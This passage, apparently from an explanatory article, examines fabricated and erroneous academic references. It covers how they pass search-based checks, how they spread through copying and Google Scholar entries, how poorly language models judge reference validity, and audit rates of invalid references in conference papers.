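where M(p) means that page p mentions a work with this title. For an invented work, the second statement becomes true as soon as someone publishes a paper that cites it. A checker with web search can then find the very bibliography it is supposed to be checking.

Requiring several mentions, as Yin's team did for titles it found only as citations in Google Scholar, does not solve the problem, because a fabricated title becomes more likely to pass the more often people copy it. The Williamson and Piattoeva paper would pass easily.

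The rule is reasonable, though, since many genuine works, including some of Tay's blog posts, appear in Google Scholar only because others have cited them. A checker that rejected all such entries would wrongly flag print-only books and other works that databases lack.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not seem to create entries from unmatched references, according to Tay, which makes them safer for academic search tools. But if their matching is too loose, they can credit a citation of an invented paper to a real one with a similar title. This inflates the real paper's citation count and misleads anyone who follows the citation.

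Xu and colleagues also tested their 13 language models as checkers with search switched on, giving each model 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers. On average the models judged 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Because the invalid references had already appeared in print, a search could have found them in bibliographies. That might explain why the models accepted about half of them, but not why they rejected 70% of the valid ones.

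### How invented references spread

Some authors may copy a false reference from an earlier paper instead of getting it from a model. Ansari found a possible example in GPTZero's NeurIPS list, a reference to "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping", supposedly by six authors at a large computer vision conference in 2022. The same false reference appears in the first version of a preprint about endoscopy, whose authors later corrected it.

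Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from the preprint during training and reproduced it. The dates make this less likely. Ansari dates the preprint's first version to 2022, but its arXiv number is from December 2024, about five months before the NeurIPS 2025 deadline. That left little time for a company to train a model on the preprint and release it. Tay also doubts that a single error appears often enough in training text for a model to learn it.

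An author could have copied the reference, or a chatbot with web search could have found it. Two authors might also have independently received the same invented reference, but this is less likely because invented titles seldom recurred in Xu and colleagues' test. Ansari reports nothing that would show which explanation is correct.

The evidence of copying is much stronger for real papers with wrong details. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for "AugMix" in 16 conference papers, and that title has 220 citations in Google Scholar. Nine other faulty titles appeared in two to seven papers each. In one case the team traced an error from a paper at a leading conference to later papers that repeated it.

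Authors who repeat an error may each have got it from the citation button behind the "AugMix" title rather than from one another. In the team's survey, 73% of respondents said they mainly take their references from Google Scholar's citation button, and only 5% copy them from other papers. A false entry in a database may therefore reach far more authors than one in a single bibliography.

Citations to nonexistent papers predate language models. A computer security paper from 2022, published before ChatGPT existed, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper. Xu and colleagues checked the conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. This is firmer evidence than Tay's example, in which some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021 but come from sources too poor for Tay to trust the dates.

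In Xu and colleagues' audit of eight conferences, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. These figures include wrong titles for real papers as well as works that nobody could trace, but they suggest that people produced a substantial share of such references before chatbots added to them.

Nobody has yet measured how often authors copy chimeric references. The closest evidence comes from Yin's team, which found a rise in works that Google Scholar lists only because someone cited them in all four of its collections of papers. But such an entry can also come from a genuine work that databases lack, or from a model that gave several authors the same fabricated reference.

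To separate these causes, researchers could search later bibliographies for confirmed fabrications. Two papers that cite the same invented title with the same misprint or impossible page number probably have a common source. Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints this way in 2003, and Tay cites their estimate that only about 20% of authors had read the papers they cited.
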